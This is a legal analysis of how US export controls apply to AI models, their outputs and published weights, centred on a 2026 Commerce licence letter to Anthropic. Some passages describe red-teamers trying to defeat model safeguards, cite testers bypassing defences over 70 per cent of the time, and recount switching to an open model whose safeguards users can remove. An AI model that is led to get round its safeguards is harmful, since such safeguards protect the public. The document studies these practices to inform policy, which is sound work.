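The result can be different if the developer in Canada asks about biology. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that the EAR control unpublished information about how to produce certain pathogens and toxins. Certain biological technology can be exported without a licence to the 43 members of the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological items and includes Canada. But BIS's *Proliferation of chemical and biological weapons* requires a licence to export technology for producing or disposing of certain toxins to any destination, including Canada. The lab would therefore need a licence if the model gave the developer an unpublished method for producing one of those toxins, but a summary of a published textbook would be outside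 the EAR.

Labs test their models for such answers. Specialists ask a model to plan each stage of making a biological weapon, try to defeat its safeguards, and record what it produces. Bloomfield and colleagues found that this testing can itself break export law, because many of the specialists are foreign. Prompts, answers and reports may all contain controlled information. An American tester in Washington who emails results to a British colleague in Palo Alto may be exporting them to the United Kingdom.

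A licence can take a month or more, while competition pushes labs to finish testing in weeks. A lab can delay its product, leave out foreign experts, or go ahead without a licence and risk penalties. The Australia Group exemption helps with many colleagues from allied countries, and BIS can grant licences that cover repeated exchanges over several years. The State Department's rules are harder to satisfy because they require authorisation for almost any sharing of controlled military information. Their exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia don't cover biological agents.

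American testers have a separate worry, because the EAR's restrictions on US persons cover services they know may assist the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think good-faith testing should not count, but they want BIS to say so, and they propose a narrow exemption for approved testing organisations. OpenAI raised a similar concern in October 2025, when it asked the White House for a general authorisation to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

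The article shows a legal risk and a developer's complaint about it, but does not identify a test that a lab abandoned. It also acknowledges the opposite effect, that a lab has a stronger reason to find controlled answers before release if it may be liable when its public model gives them.

BIS has dealt with a similar conflict before. In 2015 it received almost 300 comments on its proposed cyber controls, including concerns that they would harm legitimate security research. The United States then renegotiated the underlying international agreement, which led to the exclusion for people fixing software flaws, among other changes. Biosecurity testers are asking for comparable treatment.

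### From some answers to all access

Most of a model's answers are not controlled technology, even if some are, but the June 12 letter led Anthropic to cut off all of them. According to Rozenshtein, Commerce would have to defend a ban on all foreign access as a preventive measure, because remote use of a model is probably not an export. It would have to argue that the model can give controlled answers and that Anthropic's safeguards do not reliably stop it from doing so. That defense would depend on whether the safeguards work, which Anthropic and the government disputed.

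Later events are consistent with this argument, since Commerce withdrew the licence requirement after Anthropic strengthened Fable 5's safeguards. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) also links the return of international access to tighter guardrails.

But the argument depends on how reliable safeguards must be, and Lutnick's letter set no standard. Even a filter that blocks 99 per cent of attempts, close to the rate Anthropic reported for its new classifier, lets through 100 in every 10,000. Just Security cites research in which professional testers got past models' defences more than 70 per cent of the time. If a single controlled answer justifies a ban, Commerce could ban almost any capable model. Yet Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities.

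The Harvard Law Review essay replies that the letter named two models, not their outputs. It adds that answers the models have not yet generated may be only "potential access", which BIS does not treat as a release.

The objection about the letter's wording is the stronger one. Licence requirements apply before an export takes place, so Commerce can require a licence for a controlled answer that no lab has yet sent. It has much less basis for treating a customer who can ask a question as if she had already received the answer.

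Commerce could have written a narrower letter, requiring a licence whenever Fable 5 gave a foreign person technology for developing intrusion software. Anthropic might still have shut the model down if it could not filter those answers well enough. But the requirement would have covered only technology, which BIS has power to control. A letter cannot make answers that are not technology, such as help with a wedding speech, subject to the EAR.

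### Providers that have received no letter

If the outputs theory is right, any company whose model sends a foreign customer an answer that meets all five conditions already needs a licence or an exception, whether or not Commerce has sent it a letter. That would include Anthropic, even though Commerce has withdrawn the June 12 letter.

OpenAI's customer support appears to have taken a different view. In *Inquiry Regarding Export Classification (ECCN / EAR99) for OpenAI API*, Pham posted a support reply saying that services have no ECCN and that providing a service is not an export. This agrees with BIS's cyber guidance, under which running security-testing software from an American server is not an export. However, that guidance makes an exception for controlled technical data that accompanies a service. OpenAI's reply is a good answer about access to a model, but it does not address what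 a particular response contains.

Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* notes that export rules assume separate transfers of an identifiable item, while a hosted model is continuously available. The outputs theory fits the rules better on this point because each answer is a separate transfer, but a provider may then have to classify answers one by one. According to Just Security, an expert can take hours to decide whether information is controlled, while a model answers in seconds. Blocking whole subjects would be quicker, but the control list covers so much of aerospace, advanced manufacturing and other fields that the models would become much less useful for legitimate work.

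Just Security found that neither the Commerce Department nor the State Department had issued authoritative guidance on model outputs. Without such guidance, a cautious lab may refuse harmless technical questions that a less cautious competitor answers, and officials could choose which of many possible violations to pursue.

Labs have a more established way to manage the risk from their own foreign staff, who may use unreleased models before safeguards are in place. Universities and defence contractors already use technology control plans, which restrict access to sensitive information and record who has seen it. A lab knows its employees' nationalities, unlike those of its customers, so it could adapt such a plan by screening staff and logging their conversations with internal models.

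## Published weights and the limits set by free speech

A lab can screen its staff and log their use of a model only while it keeps the weights private. Once it posts the weights on a public website, as in case (d), anyone can copy them without identifying themselves to the lab. Publication also generally ends BIS's jurisdiction over the weights, because the EAR do not cover published technology or software.

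### What counts as published

Under § 734.7, unclassified technology or software is published once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists examples including subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, open conferences and public websites. The same rule covers technology and software, so case (d) does not depend on how BIS would classify weights.

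Developers often attach terms to a download. If a licence lets anyone copy and share the weights but forbids using them to build weapons, the weights are probably still published, because § 734.7 mentions only restrictions on dissemination, not use. They are probably not published if the licence forbids passing copies on, or if the lab chooses which applicants may download the file. Royalties seem compatible with publication. According to an archived page from the Bureau of Industry and Security, public encryption source code could qualify for a licence exception even if companies had to pay a fee to sell products based on it.

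BIS can also keep published material within the EAR by writing an exception, as it has for encryption. Published encryption software classified under 5D002 remains subject to the EAR unless it meets certain conditions. Under BIS guidance, public source code leaves the EAR once the developer has emailed the notice described in § 742.15(b), which in practice means the developer doesn't need BIS's permission. The matching object code then leaves the EAR too, if it is also public.

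A second exception covers files for making certain firearms. A file posted online remains subject to the EAR if a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use it directly to produce the gun, its frame or its receiver. This exception is the closer analogy for weights because it depends on what a machine can do with the file, not on whether a person can read it.

Both exceptions refer to particular ECCNs, and model weights no longer have one. To control published weights, BIS would have to amend § 734.7, and probably create a new ECCN for weights first. The earlier ECCN for weights, 4E091, excluded published ones.

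### Before and after posting

Once the weights in case (d) are online and anyone may copy them, the lab needs no licence under the EAR. People who download the weights, share them or carry them to another country, including China, do not need one either.

Before a lab publishes a model's weights, they are subject to the EAR unless the lab can rely on the exclusion for fundamental research in § 734.8. That exclusion covers research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, if the researchers intend to publish and are free to do so. A university group that trains a model in order to release it has a good claim to the exclusion, but a company that keeps a model closed for a year before deciding to release it has no such claim for that year.

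Some labs let the government test a model before release. Under a note to § 734.8, research that goes through voluntary government review still counts as intended for publication if the researchers release it in line with the review "and any resulting controls". A lab that ignored the reviewers' conditions could therefore lose the exclusion.

For the lab in case (d), the harder problem is whether posting the file is itself an export that needs a licence. Unpublished weights are normally EAR99, but people in embargoed countries can read a public website, and almost everything exported there needs a licence. The lab's best answer is that the weights become published when it makes them available, which happens before the first foreign download.

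BIS has taken a similar view of mass-market encryption software. It wrote in its 2011 encryption rule that a company does not violate the EAR by publishing such software, because there were "no regulatory restrictions" on making it public (quoted in Visual Compliance's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software*, 2011). BIS also has a special definition, in § 734.17, under which making 5D002 software available for transfer abroad can be an export. It would hardly have needed that definition if posting any file were already an export. The lab in case (d) can therefore post its weights without a licence.

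A company under a licence order takes a much greater risk by publishing its weights. Suppose Commerce informs a lab by letter that it needs a licence to export its model anywhere, and the lab then posts the weights online. The lab can argue that the letter applies only to items subject to the EAR, and that its model stopped being subject to the EAR once it was published. Section 734.7 does not require government approval for publication.

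Commerce would reply that the weights were still subject to the EAR when the lab uploaded them, and that the lab knew foreigners would have them within minutes. It has already treated access to a model as an export, a position Mayer Brown calls novel, and a download gives a foreigner far more than access does. *Stagg P.C. v. U.S.* offers Commerce some support. In that case, a law firm wanted to put technical data on its website, and the court ruled for the government. The case concerned the State Department's weapons regulations, under which uploading controlled data to the public internet can be a deemed export, according to Midpage's summary.

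The lab's reading fits the text of § 734.7 better. But it would let any company defeat a licence order by publishing what the order was meant to restrict, and a court might resist that result. The lab would face criminal penalties if it lost. People who downloaded the file later would be at much less legal risk, since by then anyone could get it.

| Situation | Are the weights subject to the EAR? |
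|---|---|
| A company keeps its weights secret | Yes |
| A university group trains a model as fundamental research and is free to publish it | No, if it intends to publish |
| A lab lets only approved applicants download the file | Probably yes |
| Anyone may download the file and pass it on | No |
| A US company fine-tunes public weights and keeps the result private | Yes, for the new weights |
| A lab under a licence order posts the weights | Probably not afterwards, but the posting may be a violation |

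### Whether Fable 5 was already public

After the June 12 letter, Harvard Law Review suggested that § 734.7 gave Anthropic "a plausible out" because the section exempts widely disseminated software. Fable 5 had been on general sale for three days, so it had many users.

The argument is mistaken because a model can be widely used without being published. Anthropic never released the weights to the public, so its customers had no copy of the model to pass on. Mythos 5 was even further from being published, because only selected partners could use it.

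Charging for Fable 5 would not have prevented publication, because § 734.7 expressly includes subscriptions. But offering a hosted model does not publish its weights, because subscribers can use the model without receiving them, unlike subscribers to a scientific journal, who receive the articles. A free chat app that anyone can download may still count as published software, and the public instructions for using it may also count as published. If a customer posts one of the model's answers on an open website, that answer is published too.

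Anthropic could still use the argument as a fallback. Its main position would be that prompting a model reveals none of the underlying technology, which would mean that selling access doesn't publish any of it either. But if Commerce insists that access conveys the model itself, Anthropic can answer that it was offering the model to the public. It would then have to reconcile that claim with its restrictions on who could use Fable 5, including its efforts to keep foreign adversaries out.

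### Bernstein and Junger

The First Amendment limits the government's power to stop Americans from publishing, whatever the EAR provide. Two encryption cases in the 1990s tested how far that protection extends to computer code.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued. While the case was pending, responsibility for most commercial encryption moved to the Commerce Department. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him 2–1. It held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The rules gave officials almost unlimited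 discretion, let some decisions drag on indefinitely and provided no meaningful court review.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew that ruling a few months later to rehear the case before more judges. In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, relaxed its rules, partly to take account of open-source software. The larger panel never decided the case, and a district court dismissed it in 2003 because Bernstein no longer faced a concrete threat of enforcement. The 1999 opinion is therefore not binding, though lawyers still cite its reasoning.

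Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. Commerce told him that he could export a printed book chapter containing code but might need a licence for an electronic copy. The EAR still draw this distinction for encryption source code. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The court left the rules in place and sent the case back to the lower court to consider the January changes to them. It added that courts should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's interest. The holding in Junger, unlike the one in Bernstein, is still good law in its circuit.

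### Whether weights are speech

Both courts relied on the fact that people write and read source code. The Sixth Circuit compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. Nobody reads weights that way. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters, printed at a thousand numbers a page, would fill a million 500-page volumes, and a programmer would learn nothing from reading one.

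The main argument against protecting weights as speech is that they mainly perform a function rather than express ideas. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, contrasts source code, which people use to express ideas to each other, with weights, which he argues are mainly machine-readable instructions. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a law can restrict the transmission of weights because of what they do rather than what they express, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even for source code. In 2001, for example, the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted the program's function.

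On the other side, an essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech", given what they are made from and how developers make them. If so, a restriction would have to survive strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the restriction is a narrow means of serving a compelling interest. The essay concedes that the point is contestable. Its argument also has a gap, because something made from speech need not be speech. A table of how often each word appears in English novels comes from expressive works, but a computer that uses the table to compress files is not expressing anything.

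A better argument for protection is that researchers often publish weights so that others can check a result, study how a model represents ideas or build on the work. A rule against posting the file would restrict that exchange even if no one can read the numbers unaided. This argument supports protecting some publications, such as weights released with a scientific paper, more than it supports a general right to distribute any model. It also gives little support to a company that sells a private copy to one foreign buyer.

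The law professor Peter Salib takes an intermediate position. He argues that a model's outputs are not themselves protected speech, because no protected speaker is communicating through them. But he thinks the First Amendment still applies, less strictly, when the government restricts tools that help people speak or listen. His argument is about outputs, but it suggests that cutting off a model could raise a free speech problem for its users even if neither the model nor its weights are speech.

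Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. But they also classify restrictions on open release or API access as an administrative prior restraint, so in their view the status of the weights does not settle whether such restrictions are constitutional.

The government can support its control over foreign engineers' access to weights by calling them "technology", but technology in the EAR means information, which sounds like speech. Describing weights as instructions for a machine weakens the free speech claim, but it also undermines that control by bringing them closer to object code. The two positions are not strictly inconsistent, because the EAR and the Constitution use different tests, but opposing lawyers would quote one against the other.

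The law on code is unsettled. In August 2026, *Petition and Appendix Volume 1 of 2* (2026) asked the Supreme Court to resolve a disagreement among appeals courts over when the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code". The petition challenges a February ruling by the Third Circuit. A decision for either side could affect weights, but because the case concerns code that communicates with people, courts could still treat weights differently as numbers that people can't read.

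### Safeguards for a licensing scheme

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any regime that licenses them should include First Amendment protections either way.

The classic protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time. If it wants to ban a film, it must promptly go to court and prove its case, and the court must rule quickly. Other cases require clear criteria, so that officials cannot refuse permission simply because they dislike the speaker. In 1999, the Ninth Circuit panel applied these standards to Commerce's encryption rules and found that the rules did not meet them.

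A scheme for weights based on this model might give officials a few weeks to object to a planned release, on grounds written down in advance, and let the lab publish if they did not go to court in time. These protections would burden the government relatively little if judges later decided that weights are not speech. Without them, courts could strike down the whole scheme if they decided that weights are speech. The June 12 letter included none of these protections, although it restricted a commercial service and did not stop Anthropic from publishing anything it had planned to publish.

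The strongest objection to copying the film rules is that delay does more harm with weights than with most speech. If a judge mistakenly allows publication, no later ruling can recall the copies. A scheme could address this with a brief automatic hold on publication while a court hears the case.

### The exception for informational materials

Congress has also protected the flow of information in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most Treasury sanctions, but not in the law Commerce used against Anthropic. The act's Berman Amendment bars the President from using the act to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials. Its examples include publications, films, photographs, artworks and CD-ROMs, whatever the format or means of transmission.

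In 2020 the Commerce Department tried to ban transactions with the video app TikTok under the emergency-powers act. Federal judges blocked the ban, partly because it would have indirectly restricted informational materials, which the amendment forbids. If Lutnick had relied on the same act in June 2026, Anthropic could have cited those rulings.

Its claim would still have been uncertain. The amendment allows some national security export controls, and the Treasury limits the exception to materials that already exist at the time of the transaction. Finished weights would pass that test, but a hosted model generates each answer after the customer's request. Harvard Law Review describes Fable 5 and its outputs as arguably informational materials, and Legion LegalTech made the same argument in its lawsuit.

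ECRA contains no equivalent exemption for information. A blanket exemption would fit badly in a statute that authorises controls on technology, since technology is itself a kind of information. BIS protects public information through § 734.7, which, according to the Harvard Law Review, serves the same First Amendment values. But § 734.7 is a regulation, so BIS could narrow it for weights without Congress, as it did for gun files. A lab would then have to rely on the Constitution.

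### Controls after publication

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still matter once weights are public, "but only at the right chokepoints". The developer can no longer restrict who has the file, so a useful control has to apply to something else that a user needs.

Anyone can download a large public model, but running it for thousands of users takes advanced chips that BIS already controls. BIS could also control a US company's private improvements to a public model, because the new weights are unpublished. An American who knowingly helped a foreign chemical weapons programme install a public model could violate the EAR's limits on the conduct of US persons, even though the model was free to download.

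These controls do little to restrict an ordinary user with a modest computer, and they don't cover the many good open models that come from China. Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026, after a White House official had accused the company of distilling American models on a large scale. According to Lawfare, the administration was reportedly considering sanctions, an order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and adding Moonshot to BIS's Entity List. An Entity List designation would restrict what Moonshot could receive from the United States, such as chips, but it would not stop anyone from downloading Kimi K3.

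Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) objects that, by the government's own account, the misconduct involved fraudulent access to American models and smuggled chips, not open weights. Model access and chip sales are better targets for controls, since both come before the weights are published and depend on something an American company supplies.

Restricting the models themselves would also hinder defenders. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, describes how Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models, investigated a break-in in July. American models' safeguards blocked the analysis because it involved real attack code, so the company ran a Chinese open model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines and finished the work in hours instead of the usual days. Uren also expects open models to be capable of similar attacks soon, and notes that users can easily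 remove their safeguards.

Just Security argued in August that if Washington instead stopped American labs from publishing weights, it probably could not slow China's progress and would push other countries towards Chinese models. This is plausible while Chinese labs keep releasing strong models, but Uren reports that Beijing was considering its own export restrictions.

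## The powers Commerce uses when no listed control applies

Unpublished model weights are normally EAR99, so Commerce cannot use the control list to restrict most shipments of them. But it has other powers that do not depend on an existing entry. In the June 12 letter, Lutnick cited two of them, a regulation on foreign military intelligence and a statute on emerging technologies. He could instead have added the models to the control list temporarily, as BIS did with an AI program in 2020.

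### Letters in place of knowledge

Most end-use controls depend on what the exporter knows. A company selling an unlisted laboratory pump needs a licence if it knows that the buyer will use the pump to make a biological weapon, but ordinarily not if it has no reason to suspect this. If BIS decides that certain transactions are too risky, it can send the company an is-informed letter saying that they require a licence. The company then needs one regardless of what it knows about its customers or how much it trusts them.

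ECRA provides the statutory basis for these letters. Section 4813(a)(15), in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, directs the Commerce Secretary to maintain processes for informing people, "either individually by specific notice" or by amending a rule or order, that they need a licence to export. The provision lists no grounds for requiring a licence, so BIS takes them from elsewhere, usually the end-use sections in Part 744 of the EAR. A company contesting a letter would therefore look mainly at whether its transactions fit the ground BIS cited.

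Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letters often come before published restrictions. In August 2022, for example, Nvidia disclosed that the government had required a licence, effective immediately, to export its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia, because of the risk of military use. BIS published general controls on advanced chips that October. In May 2025 it sent letters to makers of chip-design software about sales to China, but withdrew them in early July.

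The June 12 letter took effect at once, like the Nvidia requirement, and was short-lived, like the software letters. But the chip and software letters concerned products that companies supplied to buyers in one or two countries, while Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person. Just Security calls that breadth unprecedented but the use of a letter routine.

### The risk of diversion to military intelligence

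BIS added the regulation Lutnick cited, § 744.22, in January 2021 as part of new controls on military intelligence in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). Paragraph (a) of the current text, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, requires a licence to send any item subject to the EAR, listed or not, if the exporter knows it is meant, even in part, for a military-intelligence end use or end user of certain countries. These are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and the countries in two groups that include Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria.

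A "military-intelligence end user" is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed services or national guard. BIS gives Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department as examples. BIS covers other government intelligence agencies in a separate section.

A "military-intelligence end use" covers only developing, producing, operating or maintaining items on the State Department's munitions list, or in certain military entries on Commerce's own list, to support one of those organisations. If the GRU used a chatbot to summarise stolen emails, that would not obviously qualify. A licence would still be required, because the GRU is a military-intelligence end user, and either an end use or an end user is enough to trigger the requirement.

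Under paragraph (b), BIS may tell a company by letter that certain transactions need a licence, whether or not the item is listed. The requirement must apply to "specific exports", reexports or in-country transfers, and BIS must impose it "because there is an unacceptable risk" that the item will serve or reach military intelligence in the listed countries. BIS does not have to show that anyone has diverted the item or tried to, and the regulation does not define "unacceptable risk". However, the item must still be subject to the EAR, the transaction must be an export, reexport or in-country transfer, and the feared recipient or use must be one the section covers.

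BIS reviews licence applications under this section with a presumption of denial, whether the requirement comes from the exporter's own knowledge or from a letter. The applicant must also disclose everything it knows about the military-intelligence use or user. These terms make sense for a sale to a suspicious buyer in Moscow but suit a Canadian hospital badly, since an application on its behalf would have no military-intelligence user to disclose and would still face a presumption of denial.

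### Interim controls on emerging technologies

Lutnick's other authority, § 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, has no list of countries. Congress wrote it so that Commerce could control important new technologies that existing lists did not yet cover. The U.S. Code sets out the process in stages:

1. The President leads a "regular, ongoing interagency process", with Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, to identify emerging and foundational technologies. They must be essential to national security and must not already belong to certain classes of "critical technologies" in the law on foreign investment.
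2. The agencies draw on public and classified information. They must consider what other countries are developing, how controls would affect American development, and whether controls would work. The process must include a notice and comment period.
3. Commerce establishes controls on "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)", meaning technology that came out of this process. It can publish regulations or impose interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export".
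4. In choosing the level of control, Commerce must take into account which countries already face restrictions, and who might use the technology and for what. At a minimum it must require a licence for countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo.

Soon after Congress passed ECRA, the law firm Akin Gump wrote in *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) that the statute effectively requires a regular interagency process to identify emerging technologies and add controls on them to the EAR.

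In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), the four House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process. They cited § 4817(b)(2)(B), which concerns restricted countries and end users, but the process they described is in subsection (a). Their question is still a good one, and the paragraph they cited raises a second question about how Commerce accounted for differences between countries and users when it treated them all alike.

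Other parts of § 4817 suggest that Congress was thinking more of classes of technology than of a single company's product. The State Department must propose that the international export control groups list any technology identified through the process. If a group has not listed it within three years, the responsible agency may decide whether to keep a purely American control. Commerce also does not have to require a licence for the sale of a finished item that a company generally makes available to its customers. Fable 5 fits that description fairly well, but the provision does not forbid Commerce from controlling such sales.

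According to the export control expert quoted by Reuters, Commerce first used this power in the June 12 letter, almost eight years after ECRA became law.

### The general clauses

The last item in section 4813's list of Commerce's powers, paragraph (a)(16), lets the Secretary take any other action that is "necessary to carry out this subchapter" and that no other law prohibits. This paragraph is sometimes confused with the one before it, (a)(15), which covers notices to individuals. BIS often cites the whole list when it issues a rule.

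Paragraph (a)(16) supports procedures, such as an online portal for applications, more convincingly than it supports a separate power to restrict hosted AI models. Commerce could use it to defend a letter that did not clearly fall under its other powers, because Congress could not foresee every technology and told Commerce to protect American advances against unauthorised "technology transfers to foreign persons". But an action to carry out the statute has to serve the kinds of control that the statute creates. If the paragraph let Commerce restrict anything that seemed dangerous, Congress would have had little reason to write the 15 specific powers before it, or the process in § 4817.

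The same section limits all of these powers by barring Commerce from using ECRA to restrict an item that the President could not restrict under § 203(b) of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). That provision includes the Berman Amendment, which protects informational materials. Section 4817 separately bars emerging-technology controls on anything protected there. ECRA has no information exemption of its own but incorporates the one in IEEPA, although Harvard Law Review describes the amendment as a limit that the EAR lack. Anthropic could therefore have invoked the amendment directly against the June 12 letter, but it would still have had to show that a hosted model counts as informational material.

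### A temporary place on the control list

BIS can use temporary entries to list an item faster than its usual process allows. It created these entries, the 0Y521 series, in 2012 for items that warrant control but do not yet have an ECCN, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Amends Regulations Governing Export and Reexport of Geospatial Imaging Software* (2020). The Y is replaced by the letter for the item's type, so a temporary entry for software is 0D521.

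Commerce needs the concurrence of the Defense and State Departments to make such a listing, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Comments Requested on New Export Licensing Rule Affecting Imagery Analysis Software* (2020). An item qualifies if it may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or if foreign policy reasons justify a control, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Extends Temporary Export Controls on Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Software* (2021).

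On 6 January 2020, BIS used the series to control neural-network software that analyses geospatial images. The entry covered only programs with several listed features, including a graphical user interface. BIS required a licence to send the software to any country except Canada (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020). The rule took effect immediately, and BIS asked for comments afterwards.

This control is the closest precedent for the June 12 letter, because it was a fast, nearly worldwide control on an AI product. But it described the software it covered, so any company could check its own software against the description to learn whether it needed a licence. Lutnick identified the controlled items by brand name, which left Anthropic's rivals unable to make that check in June 2026.

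BIS also extended the temporary control for a year in January 2021, and it issued a further rule about the software on the day that extension was due to end.

In that later rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) called the program an "emerging technology". Akin Gump had said in *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control* (2020) that the entry was not an emerging-technology control of the kind ECRA describes, and that BIS was still studying AI and machine learning for such controls. The label made little practical difference to exporters, who needed the same licence either way. But BIS had listed the program through another procedure, so the phrase alone is poor evidence that the agencies have identified something under § 4817.

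A temporary entry could have covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 if BIS had described their capabilities or design. Mayer Brown suggests using such an entry in the future, once the government has worked out which technical parameters concern it. The entry would give all developers a common threshold. That threshold is difficult to write, and Commerce issued the June letter within about a day of hearing from Amazon.

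### Indirect routes to weights

Commerce can also influence who obtains weights by controlling the supply of chips or help with training. On 13 May 2025, the day Commerce announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which it presented as an update to its earlier advisory opinions.

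BIS warned that a company may need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider that will use them to train AI models for companies headquartered in Macau or in an arms-embargoed country such as China. A licence may also be needed when chips already abroad are switched to this use. In both cases, the requirement applies if the company knows the model will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Ordinary commercial training for a Chinese company does not meet that condition by itself, but BIS also told exporters not to ignore warning signs.

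The statement's third situation matters more to AI labs because it can apply even when nothing crosses a border. A US person may need a licence to provide "support" for training if she knows that the model will have one of these uses. An American engineer could violate the EAR by helping China's military intelligence train a model, even if she sent no chips, code or weights. BIS can also put a foreign company on the Entity List for such training without finding that it violated the EAR.

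This control applies while someone is making the weights. The policy statement does not classify the finished weights or restrict what their owner does with them.

*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a BIS rule of 15 January 2026, relaxed the policy on licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau. BIS had presumed that it would refuse these licences. Under the new rule, it decides case by case if the applicant certifies certain facts about supply, security and use.

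Some of the certifications concern models. If the buyer rents out computing power, the applicant must verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will pass on model weights trained on the chips without BIS's authorisation or to an end user not disclosed on the licence. They also must not give certain barred parties, including military-intelligence users, remote access to "any algorithm trained on" the chips.

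Suppose a cloud company in Shanghai buys H200s under such a licence and rents them to a local AI developer. Now that 4E091 is gone, the developer's weights would ordinarily be outside the EAR while they stay in China. BIS can restrict them anyway, because the chip licence is conditional on a promise about the weights. ECRA expressly lets Commerce attach conditions to licences for both US and foreign persons. Posting the weights online for anyone to download would appear to break that promise.

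The conditions do not apply to a developer that trains on Chinese chips or to an American lab's own model. But BIS wrote one condition about transferring weights and a separate one about remote access, which suggests that it does not consider giving someone access to a model to be a transfer of the model.

### Named countries and a worldwide requirement

Lutnick used § 744.22(b) to support a worldwide licence requirement, but it is unclear how a power concerned with about ten countries can support one. Mayer Brown calls this use unprecedented, and Harvard Law Review calls the citation odd.

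The text gives Commerce broader power than these descriptions suggest. The country list limits whose military intelligence can justify a licence requirement, but not where the export is going. The word "diversion" implies that an item may be sent to one place and end up in another. BIS may therefore require a licence for an export to a German company if it finds an unacceptable risk that the item will be diverted to the GRU.

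Commerce could then argue that a hosted model makes diversion unusually easy. A Russian officer can disguise his location, open an account in another person's name or buy access from a reseller in a friendly country. If Fable 5's safeguards were unreliable, any foreign account could have given such a user access to its hacking abilities. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' offensive capabilities give BIS a factual basis for its finding of risk. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled, but the regulation lets BIS rely instead on the risk of diversion to an end user.

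The phrase "specific exports" is a greater obstacle, because the letter covered every possible export of two models to every possible recipient. Commerce can argue that naming the models made the letter specific, but the word "specific" describes the exports. It would add little if naming the product were enough, since every licence requirement has to identify its item somehow. In the 2022 chip letter, Commerce used such a power more naturally, naming products and destinations that matched the risk.

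The word "because" creates a further difficulty, since the risk has to be the reason for the requirement. That is plausible for anonymous customers, but much less so for a Canadian engineer whom Anthropic had hired and whose work it could monitor. Commerce's second letter strengthens this objection, as it exempted all of Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, without excluding those from China or Russia. Axios reports that Commerce had evaluated the models' "diversion risks" before sending that letter.

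Commerce could reply that it needed two weeks to examine the company's safeguards, and that restricting everyone in the meantime was prudent. That is a reasonable defence of a short emergency measure, but it fits the statute's idea of an interim control better than it fits § 744.22(b), which requires BIS to find an unacceptable risk before it sends the letter. The regulation can support a licence requirement that extends beyond the listed countries, though probably only for recipients who pose some identifiable risk of diversion.

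### Interim controls and the process before them

The arms-embargo requirement in Section 4817 is a minimum, and the statute does not limit which other countries Commerce may cover. A worldwide control on an identified technology would be unusual but permissible, if Commerce had first considered the differences between countries and users.

The word "identified" makes the letter hard to justify under Commerce's power to impose interim controls. That power applies to technology that has come through the interagency process, and the letter arrived three days after Anthropic released the models. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified that the order had no interagency review and needed none (S&P Global, 2026).

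The first of Commerce's two possible answers relies on the word "interim". An interim control is useful only if the department can impose it before the full process ends, and the statute's example is a notice to one person. The process must "include" a comment period, but Congress did not require that period to come before every control. Commerce could therefore act first and take comments later, as BIS did with the geospatial software.

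This argument deals with timing better than it deals with identification. Congress allowed interim controls on technology already "identified", though it could have allowed them on technologies that the agencies were still considering. A control on identified technology can still be interim if it fills the time before Commerce publishes a permanent rule. ECRA's general exemption from public comment on export rules does not help the argument much either, because § 4817 separately requires public comment in this process.

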